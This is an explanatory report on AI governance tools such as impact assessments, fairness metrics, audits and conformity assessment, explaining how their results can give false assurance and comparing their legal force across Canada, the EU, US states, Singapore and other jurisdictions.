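# Evaluating the tools used to govern AI systems: what they are, where they are used, and why they can give false assurance

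## What AI governance tools are and what false assurance means

AI governance tools are instruments for examining an AI system and deciding what to do about its risks. A government department might fill in a questionnaire before it automates part of its visa processing. A bank might run software that compares the loans its model approves for men and for women, and a company that sells hiring software might pay an outside firm to audit the software. Each exercise produces a result, such as a score, a risk level or a pass, and other people rely on it, usually without having seen the system themselves.

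The tools can be wrong too. A questionnaire can leave out an important question, and a fairness metric can compare the wrong groups. People have false assurance when they place more confidence in an AI system than the tool's result supports.

The usual definition of an AI governance tool comes from *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), an international survey by the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group. That definition covers "socio-technical" tools that put the principles of trustworthy AI into practice, whether by mapping an AI system and its risks, measuring them or managing them. "Socio-technical" means that the tools concern the people and organisations around the software as well as the software itself. The definition excludes statutes, regulations and case law. These set the goals, and people use the tools to check particular systems against them. *Uncovering Areas for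 AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis* (Kaye, 2025) later used a shorter definition, tools for assessing AI systems and their risks. The longer one is more useful here because "managing" covers the fairness software that changes a model's data or outputs as well as measuring them.

### Six types of tool

Kaye and Dixon sorted the tools they found into six types.

| Type | What it contains | Example |
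|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | Advice and points to consider | Chile's standard bidding terms for public purchases of AI |
| Self-assessment questions | A checklist or questionnaire for the system's owner | The checklist in Australia's guide to automated decision-making |
| Procedural framework | Steps or a workflow for assessing or improving a system | The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
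| Technical framework | Technical methods or a detailed testing procedure | Singapore's AI Verify, with 85 testable criteria |
| Technical code or software | Programs that run on a model or its data | Code from Singapore's Veritas initiative, with which financial firms check fairness |
| Scoring or classification output | A score, a rating or a risk level | Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which runs from "little to no impact" to "very high impact" |

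The Chilean entry is a purchasing form. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, Kaye defended counting it as a governance tool, arguing that it shapes which systems agencies buy and how they think about those systems. Under Chile's guidance, the purchasing agency, rather than the vendor, should determine which fairness metrics are appropriate.

Most tools mix several types. Canada's tool combines a questionnaire with a score, and AI Verify combines guidance, a process checklist and software. An evaluator therefore has to assess each part separately, because a tool can have sensible questions but a badly weighted score, or software that computes a metric correctly but guidance that recommends the wrong metric. Kaye and Dixon also use the label "catalog" for collections of tools, such as the one the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes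 online.

### What the tools claim to show

Most of the tools in the survey focus on fairness and explainability. A fairness tool is meant to show that a system does not treat some groups of people worse than others, usually by comparing a number across groups, such as the share of applicants the system selects. Many such measures exist, and they can give conflicting results, so a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on another. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which led the Veritas work, acknowledged in its 2020 methodology that choosing among these measures is "a context-dependent ethical question with no objective or universally accepted answer".

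Explainability tools are meant to show why a system produced a particular output. Many rely on feature attribution, a family of methods that assign each input (such as income or postcode) a share of the credit for the output. These shares are supposed to reflect what the model did, but an explanation can satisfy the person reading it even when they don't.

Some privacy tools, like the risk toolkit of the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, help an organisation show that it has identified the risks to people's data and put controls in place. Others quantify how well a system or dataset protects privacy. Kaye pointed out to Hendrix that European data protection law centres on personal data, but AI systems can combine datasets and expose sensitive facts about someone even when none of the data obviously identifies them. An organisation can have the right paperwork and still run a system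 that exposes such facts.

Safety tools are used to assess harm that may not have happened yet. Testers of general-purpose models try to find out whether a model can help with something dangerous, or whether its safeguards withstand attack. A common method is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad outputs. In *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) observed that red teaming can be used to discover harms nobody foresaw, which calls for a broad set of testers who are free to explore, or to check particular safeguards, which may call for specialists and a fixed protocol. If a developer reports only that it red-teamed a model, readers can't tell which of these aims the testing served.

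### Assessment, audit, certification and assurance

As Bogen complained, people often use "auditing", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, which contributes to mismatched expectations.

Assessment is the broadest term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable models, uses it for any effort, rigorous or informal, to determine the properties of an AI system or its developer. An impact assessment is one kind, a structured questionnaire about a system's likely effects. In the UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, impact assessment anticipates effects, so a low risk level from one is a forecast. The *Portfolio* uses "impact evaluation" for examining what happened once the system was in use.

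An audit examines a system or an organisation against criteria stated beforehand and ends in a reported finding. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines an audit as gathering information and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object being audited fulfils specified requirements.

Certification adds a formal statement from an independent third party that the requirements are fulfilled. If a company issues that statement about its own product, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. Accreditation is a statement about the certifier's competence and impartiality. None of these statements is a legal guarantee by itself, and each covers only the subject it was issued for, so a buyer cannot judge an AI system from its auditor's certificate alone. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), for example,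 considers certifying the people who do assurance work and the processes they follow, but excludes the certification of AI products from its scope.

Assurance is the least settled of the four. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems, with audits and impact assessments among the techniques. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, draw a sharper line. On their account an audit looks at a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and hunts for failures, while assurance also looks at how the team built the system, continues through its whole life and aims at improvement. They concede that other researchers call much of this auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* does exactly that, with audits that cover company practices and continue throughout development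 and deployment. So the word on the cover of a report is a poor guide to what the assessors examined, and a reader has to find the scope and the criteria inside. (In "false assurance" the word has its everyday meaning, confidence.)

Definitions of "third party" differ. ISO/IEC use the term only for someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user, which rules out the customer. A consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control still counts as first party. Kim and colleagues require only that assessors be external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, would include a colleague from another department.

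### Validity, reliability and off-label use

Reliability means that an assessment gives the same result when someone repeats it or when a different person carries it out. A bathroom scale is reliable if someone who steps on it twice in a minute sees the same number both times. Validity means that an instrument measures what people say it measures. The scale is a valid measure of weight. If a gym presents it as a measure of fitness, the readings are just as steady but no longer valid, because a fit person and an unfit person can weigh the same.

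Off-label use means using a measure in a setting it wasn't designed or tested for. Suppose a parent weighs a newborn on the same scale. An error of half a kilogram hardly matters for an 80 kg adult, but for a 4 kg baby it is an eighth of the body weight, enough to make the dose of a medicine wrong.

The reliability of an AI governance tool is easier to check than its validity, since it only takes a second run or a second assessor. A tool that fails this check cannot be valid either. Kaye and Dixon cite an audit of two systems that predict job applicants' personalities. The audit found "substantial instability" in key aspects of the measurement, and the researchers concluded that neither system was a valid test.

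Validity takes more thought to assess. One approach, measurement modelling, separates a metric's goal from what the metric computes and looks for the gap between them. For example, the FACETS questionnaire from Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology produces a numerical score for responsible AI, and one of its questions is whether a conference or journal has published the model. Publication may be a sign of openness, but it is little evidence that the model treats people fairly, and a developer could improve the answer without changing the model.

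The term "off-label" comes from medicine, where doctors prescribe drugs for uses that the regulator has not approved. Kaye and Dixon's main AI example is the four-fifths rule, a US employment guideline that treats a group's selection rate as a sign of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Programmers have built the rule into fairness software that people use outside hiring and outside the United States. The World Privacy Forum found that seven of 18 tools contained or mentioned this rule or one of two contested explanation methods. An off-label use can work well, as it sometimes does with drugs, but evidence from the original setting does not show that the measure works in the new one, so someone has to test it again there.

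### How a pass can mislead

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an agency runs 100 AI systems and 30 of them have a serious fault. It checks them all with a tool that catches 60% of faulty systems and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. The tool catches 18 faulty systems and passes the other 12. It also flags 7 sound systems and passes the other 63. In all, 75 systems pass, and 12 of those, or 16%, are faulty.

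A system picked at random had a 30% chance of being faulty before the check, and one that passes has a 16% chance. The check helps, but an official who reads "pass" as "no fault" now has 12 faulty systems in service and sees no reason to look at them again.

If the tool catches only 20% of faulty systems and everything else stays the same, it misses 24 of them. Of the 87 systems that pass, 28% are faulty, so a pass lowers the chance of a fault only from 30% to 28%. The tool would still look useful to the agency, because six of the 13 systems it flagged would be faulty and the agency could point to those six faults as ones it had found and fixed.

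| Share of faulty systems caught | Systems that pass | Faulty systems among them | Chance that a passed system is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75 | 12 | 16% |
| 20% | 87 | 24 | 28% |
| 10% | 90 | 27 | 30% |

The last row is the limit. A tool that flags faulty and sound systems at the same rate leaves the odds where they were. In general, if *p* is the share of systems that are faulty, *c* the share of faulty systems the tool catches and *w* the share of sound systems it wrongly flags, the chance that a passed system is faulty is

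*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*)].

The formula also shows how a true statistic can make a poor tool look good. If only 50 of 1,000 systems are faulty, the poor tool that catches 20% of faulty systems passes 895 systems, of which 855 are sound. Its vendor could truthfully advertise that more than 95% of the systems it passes have no fault, even though 95% of the 1,000 systems were sound to begin with.

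False assurance is the difference between what people believe after a system passes and what the test results justify. An official who knows that 16% of passed systems are faulty, and plans further checks accordingly, has no false assurance, even though the tool is mediocre. A much better tool can still create false assurance if readers treat a pass as a guarantee. Financial auditors have long called a similar problem the "expectations gap", which *Frontier AI Auditing* describes as the gap between what the public believes audits guarantee and the auditors' more limited mandate. Disclaimers help only if they reach the people who rely on the result. The documentation for AI Verify states that a system tested under it may still carry risks or biases, but a customer who sees only the test report could easily miss that.

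This calculation requires the catch rate, which is usually missing. Kim and colleagues found that most existing approaches to evaluating AI systems lack empirical evidence of usability (whether the intended users find them easy to use) and effectiveness (whether they achieve their purpose, such as finding faults). To estimate a catch rate, evaluators have to run the tool on systems with known faults, such as faults they planted themselves.

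### The questions to ask, in order

Someone deciding whether to rely on a result can work through five questions. The early ones mostly require documents and the later ones require testing or fieldwork, so a bad answer early on can make that later work unnecessary.

1. What does the result decide? A 16% chance of a fault may be tolerable when the result only determines which systems to inspect next. It is much harder to accept when a pass lets a system refuse people benefits.
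2. Who vetted the tool, and on what evidence? A government's name on the website does not answer this. Nor does a review before publication answer it for good, because, as Kaye concluded from cases in Canada, Chile and Singapore, some shortcomings may come to light only when people put a tool to use.
3. Does it measure the goal? This is the question of validity, and it includes checking whether the present use is off-label. Reliability belongs here as well.
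4. Who ran it? Independence is a matter of degree. Bogen suggests asking whether the developer controlled which systems the assessors examined, what they could ask and how much of their findings came out.
5. Did anything change? Nearly all the goals people set for assessments presume, in Bogen's analysis, that the exercise will somehow move an institution to reduce the risks it finds. An evaluator can check this by looking for a system that somebody altered, delayed or withdrew because of the result.

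## Where the tools are used and what their results decide

The consequences of a result depend mostly on the rule that refers to the tool. A Canadian federal department that wants to automate decisions about people must first complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The government also offers the questionnaire to anyone under an open licence, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. A private company in another country could answer the same questions, get a rating of "very high impact" and change nothing.

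Readers can find out how much legal weight a tool has by starting with the law, directive or contract that mentions it. That text should show whether the tool is voluntary, a condition of selling to the government or a legal duty, who has to complete the assessment, and what happens if the result is bad. The dates matter too, because legislators have postponed or repealed some of these duties before they took effect.

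*AI Governance Tools*, a 2023 list from the World Privacy Forum, includes both Canada's compulsory questionnaire and Singapore's voluntary AI Verify. It gives the type and year of each tool but not its legal force, so readers cannot tell from the list that only the Canadian one is compulsory.

### The tools compared

| Place and tool | Legal weight | Who completes it | What follows from a bad result |
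|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Compulsory for federal departments | The department | The department has to add safeguards |
| Chile: standard bidding terms for AI | Binding in public tenders that use them | The agency sets the terms and bidders respond | A bidder can lose the contract |
| Singapore: AI Verify | Voluntary | The company, or a tester it hires | No legal consequence |
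| EU: conformity assessment | Compulsory for high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | The provider or an outside body, depending on the system | The provider may not sell the system |
| UK: AI assurance guidance | Voluntary | The organisation, or a firm it hires | No legal consequence under the guidance |
| US: NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | The organisation | No federal penalty |
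| New York City: bias audit of hiring software | Compulsory for employers that use such software | An independent auditor | The employer has to publish a summary |
| Colorado: law on automated decisions | No compulsory assessment; notices and human review from 1 January 2027 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| India: fairness standard | Voluntary | The developer or an independent auditor | A poor rating |
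| South Korea: impact assessment | Companies must "endeavour" to do one | The company | No fixed penalty |
| New Zealand: Model Development Lifecycle | One ministry's internal process | The ministry's staff | The ministry decides |

### Duties to run a test, with no duty to pass

In Canada the duty comes from a directive rather than a statute. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* calls the directive a "policy instrument" that sets requirements for federal departments, so it does not bind provinces or private companies. It covers federal systems that make or support an administrative decision. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an administrative decision as any decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

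The department fills in the questionnaire itself at the start of design, and again before launch to check that the answers still match the system it built. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the department to finish the assessment before the system goes into production and to publish the final results. The Secretariat maintains the tool and oversees compliance.

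The impact level determines which safeguards the department must put in place, but even a high level does not stop a project. Projects at level 2 or above, out of four, need a peer review, and higher levels require more human involvement in decisions. The dangerous error is therefore a score that is too low. If a department wrongly places a project at level 1, the directive does not require a peer review, so there may be no outsider to catch the mistake.

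*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a similar duty in New York City, where employers must get an independent bias audit of certain hiring software every year and publish a summary. The law does not set a minimum score for the software.

New Zealand's Model Development Lifecycle has a narrower reach because it was made for the models of one agency, the Ministry of Social Development, which established it in 2022. It consists of guidance and scored self-assessment questions. The ministry's staff answer the questions, and its managers decide what to do about the answers. Other New Zealand agencies have voluntarily signed the Algorithm Charter, a 2020 public commitment to use algorithms fairly and openly.

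### The EU: who has to assess which system

The European Union's AI Act will prohibit a provider (the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name) from selling a high-risk system in the EU until a conformity assessment has shown that the system meets the Act's requirements. These include requirements for risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. General-purpose models fall under a separate part of the Act.

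A system can count as high-risk because of its purpose. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. A system can also count as high-risk because it is a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one.

Providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. *Article 43*, as published online by the European Commission, calls this procedure "internal control", and it involves no outside body. So a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers or examining asylum claims will usually also decide whether the software conforms.

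Annex VI of the Act sets out three steps for internal control. The provider first checks that its quality management system (the company's written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping) meets the Act's rules. It then compares the technical documentation with the requirements for high-risk systems. Finally, it checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. If all three checks succeed, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system. A CE mark on hiring software is therefore the maker's own statement that the software complies.

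The eighth area is biometrics, which includes remote identification by face, sorting people into categories by their physical traits, and emotion recognition. The provider may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards, or "common specifications" that the Commission has issued in their place. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request to support a law. If no such standards exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, a notified body must assess the system. This is an assessment organisation that a national authority has approved for the work. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority assesses it instead.

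A notified body's assessment is more thorough than the self-assessment required of a provider. The body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation, and under Annex VII it can ask for further evidence or run its own tests if it finds the provider's tests unsatisfactory. It can also inspect the training data where relevant.

High-risk products follow the procedure in their own product law, with the AI requirements added. If a device already needs a notified body, that body also checks the AI. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, confirms that adding high-risk AI does not remove this option. To use it, the manufacturer must also have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements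 for high-risk systems.

Under the amendment, a system that is part of a regulated product and also serves a purpose listed in Annex III follows the product procedure. The amendment also moves machinery to a different part of the Act and obliges the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law. For some systems supervised by the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, the Commission will arrange for a notified body to carry out any third-party assessment, and the provider will pay that body directly.

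Before any of this, the provider has to decide whether its system is high-risk. A system in one of the Annex III areas does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does only a narrow clerical task. The provider makes that judgement itself, records it before sale and registers the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the reasoning. If the provider wrongly decides that its system is not high-risk and no authority asks, no conformity assessment takes place.

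A provider has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification to the system. If the system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned for and documented in the first assessment do not require a new one.

Under Article 43, the Commission can also replace self-assessment in the other seven areas, in whole or in part, with assessment by notified bodies. Before deciding, it must consider how effective internal control has been at preventing harm. To do so, it would need evidence such as how often self-assessed systems had faults their providers missed.

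Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, will have to assess how a high-risk system affects people's fundamental rights before they start using it. The amendment requires the AI Office to produce a template questionnaire for this assessment, including an automated version, and lets organisations refer to relevant parts of a data protection assessment they have already done.

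### The EU timetable after the 2026 amendment

In December 2026 the duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for products. The European Union postponed both in July 2026, and the current dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III areas, including hiring, credit and policing
- 28 January 2028 as the deadline for notified bodies that already assess products, and want to go on assessing the AI in them, to apply for designation under the AI Act
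- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, and for the new machinery requirements
- 2 August 2030 for older systems intended for use by public authorities

A hiring system that goes on sale before 2 December 2027 stays outside the AI Act's high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly after that date. An employer could still lawfully be using it in 2032 without anyone having assessed it under the Act. A buyer who wants to rely on EU conformity should ask when the system went on the market and what has changed since. A vendor who advertises today that its product "meets the AI Act's high-risk rules" is describing preparation for rules that do not yet apply.

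According to the amendment's preamble, the delay was caused by late technical standards and by member states that were slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible for the work, announced the first standard written to support the Act, EN 18286 on quality management systems, in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). In October the Commission announced that it had published the reference to EN 18286 in the EU's Official Journal, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) on the trade site Ingenieros.es. Under the Act, the authorities presume that a provider who follows a standard listed there complies with the rules it covers.

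That presumption covers only what the standard covers. EN 18286 concerns how a company organises its work, and a well-organised company can still build a model that makes more errors for one group than for another. Following EN 18286 alone also does not let a biometrics provider skip the notified body, because skipping it depends on standards for the system's own properties, such as accuracy and data quality.

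The people who write these standards largely decide what a pass will mean. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### US states and Colorado's change of course

No general federal law in the United States requires companies to assess their AI systems. States and cities have passed their own rules, but a requirement to use a particular tool can be dropped quickly, as happened in Colorado.

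In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI that would have required organisations using such systems for important decisions to complete an impact assessment every year. In 2025 the legislature delayed the start from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, so the assessment requirement never took effect.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official record of the new law, describes duties that start on 1 January 2027. They apply when software materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, housing, loan, insurance, health care or public benefits. Developers have to give their customers technical documentation that covers the system's known limitations. The organisation using the software has to tell people about it. If a decision goes against someone, the organisation has to explain the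 software's role in plain language within 30 days. People can ask for a human to reconsider such a decision, and they can have incorrect personal data corrected.

Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes the rewrite as a shift away from impact assessments and towards disclosures, explanations and human review. People can act on these after a bad decision, but the law no longer requires anyone to look for the problem beforehand.

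Enforcement is also limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and many of the organisations likely to use such software are exempt, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by the privacy advocacy group EPIC. Until 2030, the attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation, where a fix is possible, before taking action. In May 2026, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* that a pending legal challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the law's start date.

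In Illinois, by contrast, an employer has violated civil rights law since 1 January 2026 if its use of AI in employment decisions has a discriminatory effect. It must also notify employees that it uses AI. The state requires no particular test, but employers have a reason to test their software because they are liable for what it does even if they never test it. As of 16 June, the state had postponed the detailed rules on notices.

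Connecticut's new law, whose rules for employment software take effect on 1 October 2027, also relies on notices rather than audits. But Cunningham and Witt point out that courts and the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. A voluntary test could therefore help an employer in court, and the two sides could argue about the test's quality.

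### How voluntary tools gain legal force

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is probably the best-known voluntary tool. NIST published it in January 2023 as a guide to governing, mapping, measuring and managing AI risks. Organisations apply it to themselves. It has no pass mark and NIST issues no certificates, so readers learn little from a company's statement that it "follows the NIST framework" unless the company shows which parts it followed and what it found.

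States can still attach legal benefits to following NIST's framework, so its legal value depends on where a company is sued. Colorado's 2024 law would have given companies that followed the framework a defence in some cases. The legislature's summary of the law replacing it mentions no such defence. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review if it also substantially complies with NIST's companion guide for generative AI.

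Singapore's AI Verify has no such backing in law. A company can run it on its own premises or hire a tester, and it may show the report to customers. Singapore's media and technology regulator, which created AI Verify, has worked with NIST to map AI Verify and NIST's framework onto each other. A company can therefore reuse work done for one when it applies the other, but the mapping does not make either compulsory.

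Governments can also make fairness requirements binding through public purchasing. In 2022, ChileCompra, Chile's state procurement agency, introduced standard bidding terms for data science and AI projects. An agency that uses these terms can ask bidders to meet a fairness requirement it has chosen, and the winner is then bound by contract to meet it. The same vendor can sell the same system to a private bank without meeting the requirement, unless the bank asks for it.

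South Korea encourages assessments through a soft legal duty and public purchasing. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies offering "high-impact" systems, such as those used in hiring, lending or health care, to try to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. Other duties for the same systems, including risk management and human oversight, are firm obligations. Public bodies buying such systems must give priority to products that have been assessed. This rewards a company for doing the assessment, whatever the result.

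The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a technical body within India's Department of Telecommunications, published the country's fairness standard in 2023. The standard is a voluntary procedure for measuring bias in a system and giving it a fairness rating. Developers can apply it themselves or use an independent auditor. If a ministry required a minimum rating in a tender, the standard would have the same kind of force as Chile's terms, and it would matter a good deal whether the developer or an auditor had done the rating.

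The UK government's assurance guidance recommends techniques without requiring any of them, but a voluntary tool can help with a legal duty. Data protection law requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment before it processes personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. The Information Commissioner's optional toolkit can help with this assessment, but using it does not prove that the organisation has met its duty.

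### One test result in several places

Suppose a company tests its software for ranking job applicants and finds an impact ratio of 0.7 for women, meaning the software selects women at 70% of the rate for men.

If the company ran the test under AI Verify in Singapore, the ratio would go into a report and the company would decide what to do about it. Canada's questionnaire would not apply to a private employer. In New York City, an independent auditor would have to calculate the ratio and an employer using the software would have to publish it, but the audit law itself would not make the employer stop using the software. Colorado would not require anyone to calculate the ratio.

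In Illinois, the same figure could be evidence that an employer had broken civil rights law. In Chile, if a public agency's tender for recruitment software required a ratio of at least 0.8, the company would not meet the terms and could lose the sale to a competitor with a ratio of 0.81.

In the EU, from 2 December 2027, a provider launching the software could not lawfully sell it until the provider had examined the data for bias, taken suitable measures against any bias it found and signed a declaration that the system conforms to the AI Act. The Act sets no minimum impact ratio. The provider would be the first to judge whether 0.7 is acceptable and whether its measures were enough, because employment is one of the areas in which providers assess their own systems. A regulator might later disagree with that judgement.

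## Finding out whether a tool was tested before it was published

Most published AI governance tools come with no evidence that anyone tested them. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, examined 226 tools and found such evidence for only 82, or 36.3%. (The paper gives the number without evidence as 151, but 226 minus 82 is 144.)

The researchers used a low standard, counting a tool as validated if its own documentation mentioned any check on whether people could use it or whether it worked. Some of the 82 had only a hypothetical case study, which shows how someone might use the tool on an invented example. For others, the makers had tested the code, which can show that the software runs and computes the right formula. A third group had gone through a real-world pilot, but even a pilot may not reveal what share of faulty systems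 the tool catches.

Model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended use and performance, are among the validated tools. Their inventors illustrated them with two hypothetical case studies. Later research, which Kuehnert and colleagues cite, found that the cards' emphasis on accuracy caused people to overlook other harms. Information about those harms might have been more useful to the affected communities, which the documentation lists among the people the cards are meant to serve.

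The share of tools that have been tested may be higher than 36.3%, because Kuehnert and colleagues did not count studies that outsiders published later. They suspect that few organisations would look for such studies. They also note that some makers of unvalidated tools had consulted experts or affected groups. Consultation may well improve a tool, but it doesn't produce a test result that a reader can check.

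Some AI auditors also have doubts about the tools. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, collected 390 tools for AI audits and interviewed 35 practitioners, mostly in North America. An auditor at a start-up was "still not convinced of the validity" of some methods in popular tools. A government auditor worried that tools that vary a model's inputs may test combinations no real person would have. These are opinions from people the researchers mostly found through their own professional networks, and the researchers did not test the tools. The researchers suggest that policymakers could require academic peer review or vetting by regulators.

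### The 2023 review of government tools

Kuehnert and colleagues left out tools meant for governments and policymakers. For tools that governments publish, the best-known evidence is still the 2023 review by Kaye and Dixon. They asked a narrower question, which was whether a tool mentions, recommends or builds in any of three measures that researchers have criticised.

The three are the four-fifths rule, when people apply it outside US hiring, and SHAP and LIME, two feature attribution methods that can give misleading explanations of complex models.

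Kaye and Dixon finished their research on 31 October 2023. They surveyed more than 30 tools and related projects from national governments and international organisations, leaving out tools published by companies and most of those from state or local governments. They closely examined the 18 that fully met their definition of an AI governance tool. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Tools & Features Comparison* lists all 18. Four come from the United States, three from Singapore and two from India, including one from the state of Tamil Nadu. Australia, Canada, Chile, Dubai, Ghana, New Zealand and the UK have one each. The other two are collections, one from the OECD and one from the Inter-American Development Bank.

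Seven of the 18, or 38.9%, contained at least one of the three measures. Appendix C of the review explains the count. Only one tool, Singapore's Veritas methodology, appeared to name the four-fifths rule directly. Kaye and Dixon therefore also looked for Aequitas, AI Fairness 360 and BlackBoxAuditing, three fairness packages that draw on the rule's 80% threshold. They counted a tool even if it did no more than name one of these packages.

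| Tool | What Kaye and Dixon found | How it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Chile: standard bidding terms | LIME | A possible way to explain a system |
| Inter-American Development Bank: data science toolkit | Shapley values, the basis of SHAP | A detailed section of a workbook |
| India: responsible AI approach document | SHAP, LIME | A mention in a discussion of explainability |
| Singapore: Veritas | Four-fifths rule, Aequitas, AI Fairness 360, SHAP, LIME | References, with a caution about explanation methods |
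| Singapore: AI Verify | SHAP, AI Fairness 360 | SHAP runs inside the software |
| US Government Accountability Office: accountability framework | AI Fairness 360 | An example of guidance to consider |
| OECD: tool catalogue | All three measures | 15 separate entries |

The table shows how much the headline figure depends on counting mentions. The two clearest cases of a tool that leads people to use a criticised measure are AI Verify, which runs SHAP in its own software, and the development bank's workbook, which covers Shapley values in detail. Two out of 18 is 11%. The American framework is counted because it names AI Fairness 360 as something agencies might consider when they set goals. That package contains more than 70 fairness metrics and 10 algorithms for reducing bias, according to the OECD's *IBM AI Fairness 360* entry. Kaye and Dixon's objection concerns one algorithm, the Disparate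 Impact Remover.

One of the Veritas documents suggests SHAP or LIME but warns that such techniques "may themselves introduce bias". In an interview with Andrews, *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, Kaye acknowledged that the researchers did not know enough about Veritas to tell how much the reference to the four-fifths rule affected the way it worked.

The sample is also small. One tool more or less would move the result by almost six percentage points. Kaye and Dixon chose which tools to survey, partly to cover many regions, so the 38.9% describes these 18 tools and can't be used to estimate a worldwide share. Even if the 18 had been drawn at random from a large population of tools, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 20% to 61%.

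The count also does not show that the other 11 tools are sound, because a document that names no specific metric cannot contain a criticised one. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, for example, is among the 18, and the comparison chart lists it only as practical guidance. Kaye and Dixon did not run the tools on AI systems to see what they would miss. They noticed that some publishers had done quality checks and others had not, but they did not set out to count how many had.

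The evidence shows that official guidance from Chile to Singapore included contested measures, so a government's name on a tool does not prove that anyone checked its methods. Press coverage made the finding sound stronger than that. VentureBeat reported that more than a third of the tools included "faulty fixes", and Andrews wrote of "critical flaws".

### What a catalogue listing shows

A tool catalogue can spread a contested measure further, because people may take a listing as a recommendation. Kaye and Dixon report "at least 12" OECD entries with criticised measures in their main findings but list 15 in their appendix. The 15 are 12 entries related to SHAP or LIME and three for the fairness packages. Not all of them deserve the same criticism. Data Shapley and Beta Shapley, two of the SHAP or LIME entries, estimate how much each training example is worth to a model and are not meant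 to explain its individual outputs.

Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's work on AI governance, told Andrews that the organisation agreed with the concerns. She said it could not vet every tool and did not endorse the ones it listed. It was working on a way for people to report problems. (Dixon had herself helped to create the catalogue.)

The OECD gives contradictory accounts of its vetting for the *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It says on the catalogue's methodology page that its staff vet submissions "to ensure accuracy and objectivity", but a disclaimer at the bottom of the same page describes the tools as "not vetted or endorsed". The OECD also states in its disclosures that it does not independently verify the accuracy or validity of submissions. The staff probably check that an entry is suitable and properly described, but not that the tool works.

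The OECD's submission form has fields for a description of up to 80 words, a link and the contributor's relationship to the tool, among other things. None of the form's headings mentions test results or funding.

A program adds some entries automatically by collecting popular projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. ChatGPT assigns the projects to categories, which the OECD says are later reviewed. A project qualifies if it has unusually many "stars" and "forks", which count the users who have bookmarked or copied it. The methodology page sets the cut-off at the top 1% in one place and the top 10% in another. For these tools, popularity is weak evidence of quality. SHAP was the most popular tool for analysing model performance that Ojewale and colleagues found on GitHub, and it is one of the three measures that Kaye and Dixon criticised.

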